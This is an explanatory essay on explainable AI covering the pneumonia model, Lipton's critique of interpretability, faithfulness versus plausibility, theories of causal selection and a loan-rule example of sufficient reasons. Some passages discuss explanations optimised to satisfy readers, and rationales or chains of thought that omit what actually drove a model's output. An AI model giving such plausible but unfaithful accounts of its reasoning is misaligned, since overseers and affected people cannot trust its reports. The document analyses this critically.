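# Explanations as constructed artifacts: selectivity, incompleteness and misleading rationales in explainable AI

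## Models, outputs and the explanations attached to them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research on how to explain an AI system's outputs to its users. In this field, an explanation is an account, given to a person, of why a model produced a particular output. Somebody or something has to make that account. Separate software may compute it, a second model may write it, or the system may write it about itself.

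Most of the systems in question come from machine learning, where a computer derives a procedure from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. *Terminology*, Molnar's textbook glossary, defines a machine learning model as the learned program that maps inputs to predictions. The examples are arranged in a table, where each row is one case, such as a past borrower, and each column is a feature, such as income or the number of late payments. During training, the computer adjusts the program until its predictions fit the recorded outcomes. The trained model then takes the features of a new case and returns an output. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US standards agency NIST, uses "output" for a loan decision, a list of recommended films and the steering of an automated car. The output of a language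 model, which learns from text to produce more text, is the answer it writes.

A person can read some models directly, such as a short decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no questions. A neural network, by contrast, passes the input through many layers of multiplication by learned weights. A single prediction can take millions of multiplications, which according to Molnar's *Methods Overview* leaves a human no chance of following the path from input to output. People call such a model a black box. Alan Dix's glossary entry *black box models* allows two senses of the term, that the internal details are unavailable or that they are too complex to comprehend. A company that publishes its model's weights makes those details available, but the model remains just as complex.

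Molnar's *Goals of Interpretability* gives several reasons why people want explanations. Builders want to find mistakes in a model and improve it, and scientists want to learn about the data. Others want a justification. Officials who receive a forecast of low water supply may want to check the grounds for it before they order drought measures, and someone whose loan application a system has rejected needs to know the grounds to contest them.

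The law now backs some of these demands. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer's credit too low. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Automated credit assessment* (2025), held that such a customer is entitled to learn which personal data went into the decision and how the firm used them. The court added that handing over the algorithm would not meet this requirement, because it is neither concise nor intelligible enough. Regulation B, the American rule on credit applications, imposes a similar requirement. According to the CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023), guidance from the federal regulator of consumer finance, a lender that refuses credit must give specific, principal reasons that accurately describe the factors it actually considered. Both authorities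 want an explanation that is shorter than the model but still describes it accurately.

### The pneumonia model

Lipton and Molnar both use a medical case to show what can hide in an accurate model. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, tell it at first hand. In the mid-1990s a project on the cost of health care tested whether machine learning could predict a pneumonia patient's probability of death, so that hospitals could admit the patients at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up weighted features. (AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk: 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.)

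The project also tried a method that learns readable rules. It was less accurate, but the researchers noticed that one of its rules linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The model had no feature for care after admission, as *Goals of Interpretability* points out, so it could learn only the link between asthma and survival. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatic patients home, even though their lower death rate depended on intensive care.

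Caruana and colleagues reason that if the rule learner had found this pattern, then "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too". In slides from two years later, *Transparent ML*, Caruana (2017) says "probably", which seems more accurate because nobody had seen the pattern inside the networks.

The researchers chose logistic regression over the networks. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing one weight. They could also have repaired the networks for asthma, for example by retraining them without the asthmatic patients, but they worried about what else the networks might have learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, might also have received aggressive treatment, leading the networks to rate them as safe to send home. Because nobody could read the networks, the researchers had no list of such patterns to check.

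Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and trained a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature plus a few terms for pairs of features. Doctors can inspect a plot of each curve. The asthma pattern turned up again, along with two similar patterns that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. The researchers suspect the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, but say this needs investigation.

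The curve for asthma shows what the model relies on, but not why asthmatic patients survived. To explain that, the researchers had to know how the hospitals treated them. Caruana and colleagues state explicitly that their models are not causal and that human experts have to work out the reasons behind the associations.

### What an explanation can look like

A doctor can read the explanation directly from a model like that one. Explaining a black box's output requires an explanation method, a procedure that takes a model and an output and returns an explanation. These explanations take quite different forms.

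A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. Caruana and colleagues give the example of a patient with a 93% predicted chance of returning to hospital within 30 days. They display the six largest of 4,456 terms, including 40 past inpatient visits, which add 0.31 to the risk score, and 19 visits in the last twelve months, which add 0.30. The six terms add up to about 1.5, but the patient's total score is nearly 5 points above the baseline, so most of the prediction comes from terms that aren't displayed. These numbers are exact because the model adds the terms to get the score. For a black-box model, methods such as LIME and SHAP have to estimate them.

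A saliency map does a similar job for images by highlighting the parts of a picture that would most influence the output if they changed. Lipton (2016) warns in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the starting point for much of the later criticism, that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

A surrogate model is a simpler model that people fit to imitate a complex one and then interpret in its place. It may imitate the complex model on all inputs or only on those close to the case being explained. Either way, people are interpreting a different model from the one that made the decision.

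A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. Phillips and colleagues give the everyday example that if you had arrived at the platform 15 minutes earlier, you would have caught the train. The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested that such information might suit people with a poor automated credit rating. Firms also have a reason to like it, since it need not reveal how the model works.

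Explanation by example points to other cases that the model treats as close to the new one. Lipton's example is a tumour classified as malignant because the model treats it as very close to certain other tumours. Doctors do something similar when they cite case studies to support a treatment plan.

A written rationale gives reasons for an answer in ordinary language. It can come from a separate model. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose actions and another learned to produce explanations like those human players had given for their own actions. He notes that these explanations might not describe the first model's decisions, however plausible they looked. A language model can also write a rationale for its own answer.

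A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer, so it can influence that answer, unlike a rationale written afterwards. The text may still omit some of what influenced the answer.

### Right, true and convincing

Someone reading an output and its explanation can ask whether the output is right, whether the explanation is true of the model, and whether the explanation is convincing. Readers can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to the others. Phillips and colleagues distinguish decision accuracy, which concerns the output, from explanation accuracy, which concerns whether the explanation correctly reflects how the system reached that output. They also want explanations to be "meaningful", by which they mean that the intended readers can understand them, though a reader can understand an explanation without being convinced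 by it.

A well-known image classifier built to tell wolves from dogs relied on snow in the background. Molnar's *Introduction* lists it among several models whose flaws did not lower their scores on test data. Suppose this classifier correctly labels a photograph of a wolf in the snow. Explaining the label by pointing to the snow would describe the model accurately, but would convince nobody that the animal is a wolf. Nearly everybody would be convinced by an explanation that cited the wolf's muzzle and ears, though it would be false because the model relied on the snow. The label is correct whichever explanation is given, so checking it does not help the reader decide which one to accept.

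Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches the process that produced the output, and plausible if it convinces a reader. The asthma rule was faithful but implausible to anyone with medical knowledge, which made it useful because the researchers' disbelief led them to the fault. If the system had given a more plausible explanation, such as one about age and blood pressure, they might have had no reason to look further. The model's prediction that asthmatic patients had a low risk of death was fair if they would go to intensive care, but dangerously wrong if they stayed at home. The project wanted the prediction in order to decide who could stay at home.

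Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why do explanations fail?* that an explanation succeeds only if the model predicts accurately, the explanation is faithful and addresses the user's needs, and the user understands it and uses it properly. Requiring an accurate prediction seems too strict as a general condition, since the asthma rule was most useful for exposing a prediction that doctors could not safely use. But they are right that a user may accept a misleading explanation without noticing. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, raise a similar concern about where explanations come from. An explanation may draw on the decision process itself or come from an observer who only watched the system from outside, and the person who receives it may have no way to tell which.

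### A loan rule

Real models are too large for anyone to check an explanation against every step of the calculation. A model that fits on one line avoids this difficulty. Suppose that a lender's system applies the following rule:

approve if (steady income OR collateral) AND no recent default

A loan applicant has no steady income, no collateral (property the lender may take if the borrower fails to repay) and a recent default (a failure to repay). The system refuses the loan, and the applicant asks why.

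Critics make three complaints about AI explanations. The explanations are produced after the output, in a separate step. They are selective, giving some causes of the output and omitting others that also mattered. They can also mislead readers into believing something false about the model.

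## Lipton's argument in "The Mythos of Model Interpretability"

Lipton presented *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* at a machine learning workshop in 2016 and published a revised version in *Communications of the ACM* in 2018. His warning that explanations can mislead takes up one paragraph near the end. Most of the paper is about the word "interpretable", which researchers were applying to their models without defining it. He reasoned that either everybody agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and claims about it had a "quasi-scientific character". He surveyed the literature and concluded that it was ill-defined. Researchers were using it for several different properties, which they wanted for different reasons.

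### What people want from an interpretable model

The usual way to score a model is to compare its predictions with recorded outcomes. Someone who has those scores and still asks for an interpretation must want something the scores don't measure. Lipton thinks this happens when the training objective, usually just to make few errors, doesn't match what people care about. An employer may want a hiring algorithm to be ethical and legal as well as good at finding productive staff, but nobody knows how to write a function that measures ethics. The 2018 version adds the example of an image classifier trained on pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. It may label everything orange a basketball and still score well on test images from the same collection.

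He finds five aims behind the demand: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness and fair decisions.

Many researchers say they want trust, a term Lipton finds vague. If trust means confidence that a model performs well, good test scores can supply it and an interpretation adds nothing. But people may also care about which cases the model gets wrong. If it fails only where humans fail too, handing over control makes results no worse. A model that fails on cases humans find easy still needs supervision. People may also trust a model in only one respect. A police force might trust a model to forecast crime accurately but not to account for racial bias in its training data or for the effect of its forecasts on where officers patrol.

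Researchers interested in causality hope to learn about the world from a model, as when a simple regression links smoking to lung cancer. An unobserved factor could always explain such a link, so it is only a hypothesis until somebody tests it. Transferability means that a model keeps working when conditions change. Lipton's examples of failure include the pneumonia model and credit scoring, where the people being scored react to the score. A borrower can improve her debt ratio by requesting a higher credit limit and spending the same as before, even though this doesn't make her better able to repay.

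To illustrate informativeness, Lipton imagines a doctoral student who asks her adviser where to submit a paper. If the adviser only names a conference, the advice may be good, but the student can't combine it with what she already knows. The last aim, fair decisions, comes up when courts use software to predict reoffending, because an accuracy score can't rule out racial discrimination. In the 2016 version, Lipton also asks how anyone could prove that a legally required explanation is correct and "not merely appeasing", a question the revision leaves out. He adds that people can contest an explanation only if its claims are specific enough to be false.

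These aims have such different requirements that there is little reason to expect a method that serves one well to serve another. Similar past cases, for example, may help a doctor think about a diagnosis, but they would be poor evidence about discrimination.

### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

Lipton sorts the proposed remedies into transparency, which lets a person follow how the model works, and post-hoc explanation, which extracts information from a model after training. Later surveys such as *A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models* (2019) adopted this division, though Lipton says it isn't absolute.

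Transparency can apply to the whole model, its parts or its training. Lipton calls a model *simulatable* if a person can take the inputs and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The loan rule easily meets this definition. No type of model meets it once the model is large enough, so a large decision tree may be less transparent than a small neural network. Trees complicate the definition because each case follows only one path from the root to a leaf, so a person might be able to trace one decision through a tree that is too big to understand as a whole.

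A model is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. For example, a node in a decision tree might represent all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. A model with anonymous or heavily processed inputs is not decomposable. The hospital readmission model is decomposable, but its thousands of terms make it too big for a person to simulate. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges on a unique solution, but there is no such guarantee for deep neural networks. Lipton notes that humans have none of these kinds of transparency.

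He divides post-hoc explanations into text, visualisations, local explanations and explanations by example. His cases vary a lot:

- Text: a recommender system learned to predict ratings and, at the same time, to model the words in product reviews. Its developers could then explain a recommendation by the top words of the topics that matched both the user and the product.
- Visualisation: researchers altered images so as to excite chosen nodes in an image classifier, and dog faces appeared all over the pictures, probably because the training images included so many animals.
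- Local explanation: LIME fits a small linear surrogate model to a complex model's behaviour around one input.
- Example: the researchers behind word2vec, a model that places words as points in a space, listed the nearest neighbours of a word to see which relationships the model had learned.

In 2018 Lipton complained that discussions of such explanations dealt with their form and appeal, while nobody had a rigorous standard for whether they were correct. Some researchers had avoided the problem by asking people which explanations they preferred. Similarly, he argued that LIME has settings that change the explanation, and that nobody can say which settings are right without a properly defined objective.

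### Why linear models aren't always easier to interpret

Lipton concludes that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than neural networks, that anyone making a claim about interpretability must specify what they mean by the term, that transparency may conflict with the broader goals of AI, and that post-hoc explanations can mislead.

The point about linear models goes against a common belief. Since a linear model just adds up weighted features, the weights seem to show how much each feature matters. Lipton replies that a weight depends on which other features the model has. The weight that links vaccination to the risk of flu may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or weak immunity. He gives no figures, but invented ones show how this can happen. Suppose that vaccination halves everyone's risk, and that elderly people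 are both more likely to catch flu and more likely to get vaccinated:

| Group | Vaccinated people who caught flu | Unvaccinated people who caught flu |
|---|---|---|
| Elderly | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Younger | 2 of 200 (1%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| Everyone | 82 of 1,000 (8.2%) | 56 of 1,000 (5.6%) |

A model without a feature for age has only the bottom row to learn from, so it gives vaccination a positive weight, as if the vaccine caused flu. With age included, the weight turns negative. Both weights exactly describe how their models compute predictions, but it is a mistake to read them as facts about the vaccine. The example is therefore an objection to drawing causal conclusions from a linear model's weights, but not to using them to understand how the model reached its output.

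In a 2015 KDnuggets essay, *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, Lipton imagined a linear model that diagnoses diabetes. If the model used only a handful of features, a program could describe the largest contributions in a sentence about sugar intake and body mass. But if it used a million, the evidence might be spread thinly over all of them, and he doubted that a sentence about a few prominent ones would describe the model faithfully. He pointed out that people often build models because they want to use more features than anyone could keep track of. It may be unreasonable to expect a short summary of such a model.

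Linear models also often need heavily hand-engineered features to match the performance of neural networks, and their weights then apply to features a reader would not recognise. Neural networks can work on nearly raw data. Lipton therefore thinks the choice is often between understanding the training procedure, where linear models have the advantage, and understanding the features. This seems right, but he only denies that linear models are *always* easier to interpret. With the same few, meaningful features, a linear model is still much easier to follow than a deep network.

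### The warning about misleading explanations

Lipton warns against embracing post-hoc explanations blindly, "especially when optimized to placate subjective demands". Somebody might, deliberately or not, optimise an algorithm to produce explanations that are plausible but misleading. Put together with remarks elsewhere in the paper, the warning comes to something like this:

Premise 1: The process that makes a decision and the process that explains it may be separate.

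Premise 2: People may optimise explanations to satisfy whoever receives them.

Premise 3: An explanation can satisfy people without describing the decision.

Conclusion: Post-hoc explanations can mislead, and a reader's satisfaction with one is poor evidence that it is true.

One of Lipton's examples is a game-playing agent whose explanations imitate those of human players, but he seems to cite the wrong paper for it. *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL* (Krening, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that did nearly the reverse and learned to play Mario Bros. from explanations that people gave it. Two of the same researchers also worked on a system that fits his description much better. *Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) presents that system, which was built for Frogger, an arcade game in which the player steers a frog past cars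 and across floating logs. One program learned from rewards how to choose moves, and a separate neural network turned the game state and the chosen move into a sentence.

This system separates deciding from explaining by design, and Ehsan and colleagues say openly that its sentences need not reflect the true decision process. Lipton makes a weaker claim about humans, that the two processes may be distinct "for all we know". A year after the workshop, in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, Lipton (2017) defended human explanations against people who dismiss them altogether. Every speaker at a conference, he points out, can explain why they submitted a paper and how they expected this to lead to a trip to California. People may lie or leave things out, but he thinks it goes against common sense to conclude that they can't explain their actions at all. An explanation produced separately from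 a decision can still be accurate if something ties it to that decision. For example, a reporter can accurately describe a decision she had no part in if she has good access to how it came about.

The Frogger system was trained to imitate how people explain their own moves. Ehsan and colleagues recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played, collected 225 explained moves and wrote a grammar that generates similar sentences, which the network learned to reproduce. On three versions of the game, the network produced the kind of sentence the grammar would generate for the situation 69% to 80% of the time. Even a perfect score would have shown only that the network explains moves as people do, not why the program made them.

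Some methods don't have an audience built into them like this. A saliency map, for example, is calculated from the model without using anyone's approval. But people can also optimise explanations by choosing which ones to keep. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a critique of explainable AI by researchers in the field, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. To evaluate their explanations, 44% compared them with expert knowledge, and 24% either didn't check faithfulness or assumed it. Comparing explanations with expert knowledge is a sensible way to find faults in the model, but as a test of the explanations it favours those that match what experts already believe. It would have counted against a faithful report that a model treats asthma as protective.

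Ehsan and colleagues have some direct evidence on whether people's satisfaction with an explanation can diverge from its accuracy. They asked 53 adults to imagine living inside a protective dome and relying on robots to fetch their food. Three robots performed the task identically. One gave the humanlike sentences, another only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and the third displayed numerical utilities, its estimates of how good each move was. The robot with the humanlike sentences got the most first places, and one participant felt able to get into its "mind". The numerical robot got the most last places. If the program chose its moves by those numbers, people were least satisfied with the account closest to the decision. That is understandable, since a bare number means little to a layperson, but it shows that their satisfaction depended on something other than faithfulness.

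Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) made the gap clearer in a follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation*. They trained two versions of the sentence-writing network on over 2,000 explained moves from 60 players. One version received only the area around the frog, and the other received the whole board. For the same step to the right, the narrow version explained that there were cars to the left and in front, while the whole-board version explained that a central position leaves more time to react to cars from either side. Human players had made the moves in this study, and neither network had access to what they were thinking at the time. When the researchers asked which style inspired more confidence in the agent's ability, 48 people chose the whole-board version and 15 the narrow one, a difference that came from the writing because the moves were the same.

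These readers didn't accept just any explanation. In a companion experiment with 128 people, randomly chosen explanations got much lower ratings, and participants complained about irrelevant details and objects that weren't there. People checked the explanations against the screen but had no way to check them against the decision.

Lipton's other illustration is weaker. He writes that journalists and social scientists "have demonstrated" that admissions decisions credited to virtues like leadership or originality often disguise racial or gender discrimination. His only source is a 2014 *New York Times* opinion piece by Yascha Mounk. As the Cato Institute summarised it, Mounk compared Harvard's treatment of Asian American applicants with its use of "character and fitness" against Jewish applicants a century ago. Courts examined the question in detail after Students for Fair Admissions sued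 Harvard. According to The Harvard Crimson, the trial court found that 22.6% of white applicants and 18% of Asian American applicants received a personal rating better than 3+, although Asian Americans did slightly better on extracurricular activities.

That gap could come from bias or from differences in the applications. A federal court upheld Harvard's programme in 2019, and an appeals court did the same in 2020 (Education Week, *Supreme Court Ends Affirmative Action in College Admissions*, 2023). The Supreme Court then ended affirmative action, but a ruling on the open use of race doesn't settle whether words like "leadership" were hiding it, so "demonstrated" is too strong. The case better illustrates Lipton's point about contesting explanations. "Leadership" is so vague that a rejected applicant would struggle to prove it wrong, and people still disagreed about what the ratings had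 measured even after a lawsuit that used statistics on them.

Lipton's argument is sound as a claim that post-hoc explanations can mislead. It includes no estimate of how often they do, and that frequency depends on the method, the model and the reader.

### What he concedes

Despite the warning, Lipton accepts that a post-hoc explanation can be useful without revealing how the model works, and that explaining a model afterwards lets people keep one that predicts well. Neural networks have an advantage here because they learn rich representations that researchers can visualise or put into words. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) also defends post-hoc methods, arguing that they aid scientific discovery, and distinguishes understanding a model from understanding the phenomenon it models. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024), however, finds few post-hoc methods whose explanations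 are consistently faithful. The faithfulness of feature attributions varies with the task and the model, so a good result in one setting is weak evidence of faithfulness in another.

Lipton also concedes that demanding transparency can make models less accurate, though the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks people exaggerate this loss. Hospitals might win doctors' trust by using models that doctors can follow, but provide worse care in the long run than they could have. Lipton wants anyone who gives up predictive power to be sure that they aren't just yielding to an institution's prejudice against new methods. The pneumonia researchers had a better reason to give some up, because they feared that the networks contained other hidden patterns.

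### Stating the objective and meeting it

The philosopher Maya Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, agrees with Lipton that "interpretability" lacks a precise meaning, but goes further and questions whether researchers should pursue it. She argues that people usually want interpretability to achieve something else, such as justifying decisions or avoiding discrimination, and that they may be able to do so without interpreting the model. On her view, people who call this a "black box problem" mistake one possible solution, interpretability, for the problem itself.

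Krishnan's approach works well for some of Lipton's aims. A regulator who suspects a lender of discrimination can compare approval rates and defaults across groups without knowing how the model works. The approach works less well for an applicant who wants to contest a refusal, because she needs to know the grounds. The asthma pattern is harder still, because the model would have passed a test against the hospital records. To find the problem, someone had to see what the model had learned or already suspect it.

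Lipton would keep the word "interpretability" but require people to specify what they mean by it. Researchers who offer a post-hoc method should state a clear objective and give evidence that the method achieves it. In his 2017 paper, he adds that they should first find out what doctors, lenders and others want, and whether it is feasible. For example, if people want a lender who understands what a loan is, no explanation method can make today's models meet that demand.

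Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, makes the demand more exact in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about a paper she wrote with Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun. They ask anyone who proposes an explanation method to name a decision that it should improve and to model how people will use the explanation. Given the model, the prediction f(x) and the explanation E(x, f(x)) contain no information about a case beyond its features, x. An ideal reasoner who already has x, and knows how such features relate to outcomes, therefore gains nothing from the explanation. Explanations can help real people only because people don't extract all the useful information from x. Before running any experiment, researchers can therefore calculate how much better the ideal reasoner would decide with x than without it. If the gain is small, no explanation of this kind can help much with that decision.

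Ten years after the workshop, Moshkovitz and colleagues make much the same demand as Lipton, without citing him. They used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers on explainability from the main machine learning conferences. Of these papers, 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what the explanations were supposed to achieve. The field does better on evidence than Lipton's complaint would suggest, since 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness, though only 11% included a study with users. These figures are rough. The language model recorded what the papers claimed, not whether the tests were any good, and its answers matched the researchers' on 88% of the only 25 they checked by hand. The tests also measure different things, so a method may pass one and fail another.

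Moshkovitz and colleagues give counterfactual explanations as an example of a well-defined objective, which is to find the smallest feasible change to the input that would change the output. Even a perfectly faithful explanation can be useless to an applicant if it names a change to her age. They want experiments with people to measure whether explanations improve performance on a task, rather than whether people find them plausible or satisfying. Measuring performance would remove much of the incentive that worried Lipton.

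Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explainable AI lacks the clear measure of progress that deep learning had in its improving predictions. This is their reply to the objection that deep learning also began with methods that worked and developed theory later. Their survey supports their argument. Of the 34 respondents, 44% said explanation methods had helped significantly, and 44% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality.

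## Why every explanation selects among causes

People leave out causes whenever they explain anything to each other, so the selectivity that critics see in AI explanations can't by itself be what is wrong with them. Philosophers and psychologists have studied how people choose among causes, and their work helps show when leaving some out does harm.

### The causes of a car crash

David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, describes a car crash that had several causes: an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. If any one of them had been absent, the crash would not have happened, or would have been much less likely. Each cause has its own causes. The driver's recklessness goes back to his upbringing, and even his grandmother's birth is part of what Lewis calls the causal history of the crash. He thinks such histories are either "infinite or merely enormous".

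David Lewis's thesis is that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. An explainer might name one cause, trace a chain of several, or say something more abstract. The information can also be negative. If someone asks why a CIA agent was there when a head of state dropped dead, and hears that it was a coincidence, they learn that the causal history contains no plot. A complete explanation would be the whole truth about the causal history. Nobody could know or convey all of that, so why-questions get only partial answers, unlike "Who did it?", which may have a complete answer such as "Professor Plum".

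One witness may say that the cause of a crash was a bald tyre, another that it was the driver's drinking, and a third that it was the driver's bad upbringing. Lewis thinks all three can be right about the causal history. They disagree only about which part of it matters most for some purpose, such as assigning blame or preventing the next crash.

If every explanation is incomplete, incompleteness can't be a fault in itself. Lewis lists seven ways an explainer can do badly, several of which are possible even when everything the explainer says is true. The information may be false, too limited, correct only by luck, already known to the person, not what they wanted to know, or too hard to take in. The explainer may also fail to correct a false belief the person has about the causes.

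### How people pick a cause

Lewis was not interested in how people single out one cause as "the" cause. In a 1973 passage quoted in Woodward's *What Explains Causal Selection?*, he called this "invidious discrimination" and said he had nothing to say about its principles. According to *Causal selection in context* (2025), most philosophers who discuss the matter conclude that the choice is pragmatic in some sense, but disagree about whether that makes it arbitrary.

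Germund Hesslow argued that the way people select among causes isn't arbitrary, because different people tend to make similar choices. Tim Miller's 2017 survey, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, summarises his theory. Hesslow holds that we always explain why one object has a property that certain comparison objects lack. A cause that they all share can't account for the difference, so people pass over it. For example, the space shuttle Challenger could not have exploded in 1986 without oxygen in the atmosphere, but every other shuttle launched into the same atmosphere. People cite Challenger's faulty seals instead, because most other shuttles did not have them.

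Experiments support the idea that people favour unusual causes. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told participants about a Mr Jones, who died when a teenager on drugs drove a truck into his car. In one version, Jones had taken an unusual route home, and in another he had taken his normal route but left early. The participants imagined being his family and completed a sentence beginning "if only". They tended to undo whichever thing was unusual in their version. When asked to imagine being the teenager's family, they more often undid something the teenager had done. The psychologist Denis Hilton counted over 20 events and 30 causes in this story of a few paragraphs, all relevant to the accident.

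According to Woodward, which cause people favor also depends on how the causes combine. When an outcome needs two causes, as when lightning sets fire to dry leaves, people give the unusual one, the lightning, a higher rating. They do the same with a cause that breaks a rule. In one story, staff may take pens from a secretary's desk but professors may not. A staff member and a professor each take one, and the secretary has no pen left to write down an important message. People rate the professor's action as more of a cause than the staff member's, although both contributed. But when either cause would have been enough on its own, people favor the more normal one.

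Woodward thinks these habits are often useful, for example because they lead people to the cause that would be best to change. But he also says that people sometimes select causes they shouldn't, given their own goals. A choice can therefore follow a regular pattern and still be wrong for the person who needs the explanation.

### "Why this rather than that?"

In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton (unrelated to Zachary Lipton's paper) starts by noting that a cause may explain an event to one person but not to another. An Indian peasant may explain a famine by the drought, while an official at the World Health Organization cites the government's failure to store enough food. Lipton suggests that they are answering different questions. The drought explains why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, while the lack of reserves may explain why the famine is in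 India rather than in some other country. He calls the alternative in such a question the foil.

Lewis held that we explain why one thing happened rather than another by citing a cause of the first that would not have been a cause of the second. For example, he visited Melbourne rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good friends and plenty of trains also helped to cause the visit, but it does not explain why he chose Melbourne over Oxford, because it would equally have helped to cause a visit to Oxford.

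Peter Lipton objects that this test is too easy to pass. Suppose that Oxford had invited Lewis as well. The Monash invitation would still pass, since it would never have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain his choice. Lipton requires an actual difference, a cause in one case that has no counterpart in the other. For example, Smith's untreated syphilis explains why he rather than Jones developed paresis, a complication of the disease, only if Jones didn't have syphilis too. This works like a controlled experiment, which compares two cases that are alike except for one factor. Lipton admits that real cases seldom differ in only one way, and that he still needs to work out what an explanation requires when there are several differences.

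*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, who doubts that all explanations involve a contrast and argues that traditional theories could handle contrasts anyway. But it is enough here that many why-questions have a foil, and that changing the foil can change which causes are relevant.

Miller applied this research to AI because he thought that most researchers on explainable AI were relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He concluded that explanations are contrastive, selected and social. People ask why one thing happened instead of another. They expect one or two causes, not all of them, and biases influence which ones they select. They explain things in conversation, taking into account what the listener already believes. On this view, software that prints a full chain of causes has not yet explained anything to a layperson.

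His example is an imaginary system that sorts pictures of insects and spiders. A person asks why it labelled a picture a spider instead of a beetle, and it replies that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. The person points out that an octopus can have eight legs too, and learns that the system was built to classify only arthropods. Each answer leaves out almost everything, but this does little harm because the person can ask about what is missing.

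Miller's findings describe what people do and prefer, which is not always what would inform them best. In one study he reports, people thought it more likely that Fred went to a restaurant because he was hungry and had money in his pocket than that he went because he was hungry. This is an error, because two things are never more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. An explanation method that copies human habits may also copy errors like this.

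### One refusal, two sufficient reasons

The loan rule is small enough to show everything that an explanation leaves out:

approve if (steady income OR collateral) AND no recent default

The applicant fails every part of it. A *sufficient reason* for her refusal is a set of facts that guarantees it whatever the other facts are, and that contains no fact it could do without. There are two:

- she has a recent default
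- she has no steady income and no collateral

Both explanations are true and describe the rule faithfully, but each omits the reason the other gives. "No steady income" is not a sufficient reason, because the lender approves people without steady income if they have collateral and no recent default.

This case differs from Lewis's crash, which depended on every one of its causes. The applicant's default was enough for a refusal, but without it the lender would still have refused her for having neither income nor collateral. The three facts also matter equally under a measure of responsibility by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, which Miller describes. The measure is based on how many other things would have to change before a given fact made the difference. If that number is N, the fact's responsibility is 1/(N + 1). N is 1 for each of the applicant's three facts, so each has a responsibility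 of one half, and the measure gives no basis for choosing among them.

Suppose that the lender's letter mentions only the default. The applicant waits until it no longer counts as recent and applies again.

| What she changes | Steady income | Collateral | Recent default | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | Yes | Refusal |
| Waits | No | No | No | Refusal |
| Finds a steady job | Yes | No | Yes | Refusal |
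| Waits and finds a steady job | Yes | No | No | Approval |
| Waits and offers collateral | No | Yes | No | Approval |

To reverse a decision, a person has to change at least one fact in every sufficient reason for it, since any reason left intact still guarantees the same result. A loan applicant who knows only one of these reasons can't work out what to do. She may fix the only fault she knows about and be refused again because no single change would have worked.

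Contrastive questions don't automatically solve this. Everyone the lender approves has no recent default and has income, collateral or both, so they differ from her in at least two ways. If she asks why the lender refused her and approved her neighbour, "because of your default" names a real difference between them, but it isn't the answer she needs. Peter Lipton left this problem of several differences open.

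Explaining a larger model means choosing from many more reasons. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), a mathematical study, finds that sufficient reasons always exist but can be numerous, especially when features can take many values. Necessary reasons are more concise, but some outputs don't have any.

The loan rule also illustrates three properties of explanations that critics sometimes confuse. "You have a recent default" is *incomplete* for any reader, because it leaves out part of what produced the refusal. For an auditor who only wants to know whether the rule permitted the lender to refuse, the statement is *selective for a purpose*, because one sufficient reason answers that question. For the applicant, who wants to know how to get a loan, it is *true yet misleading*, because she will naturally assume that nothing else stood in her way.

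Nobody told the applicant that the default was the only obstacle, but a person who asks why and hears one reason tends to take it as the whole problem. As Lewis says, when people explain things, "literal meaning and background work together". The letter's fault is worse than the last one on his list because it creates a false belief instead of just failing to correct one. Comparing the letter with the rule would reveal nothing wrong, because the harm comes from what the applicant infers.

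The lender could easily fix this by writing that her default was enough for a refusal but that there were other grounds too. The explanation would still be incomplete, but it would no longer suggest that clearing the default will get her the loan. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) similarly defines a counterfactual explanation as one that must specify the other facts it relies on. For this applicant, such an explanation might be that having no recent default would have got her the loan if she had also had a steady income.

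### Principal reasons in American credit law

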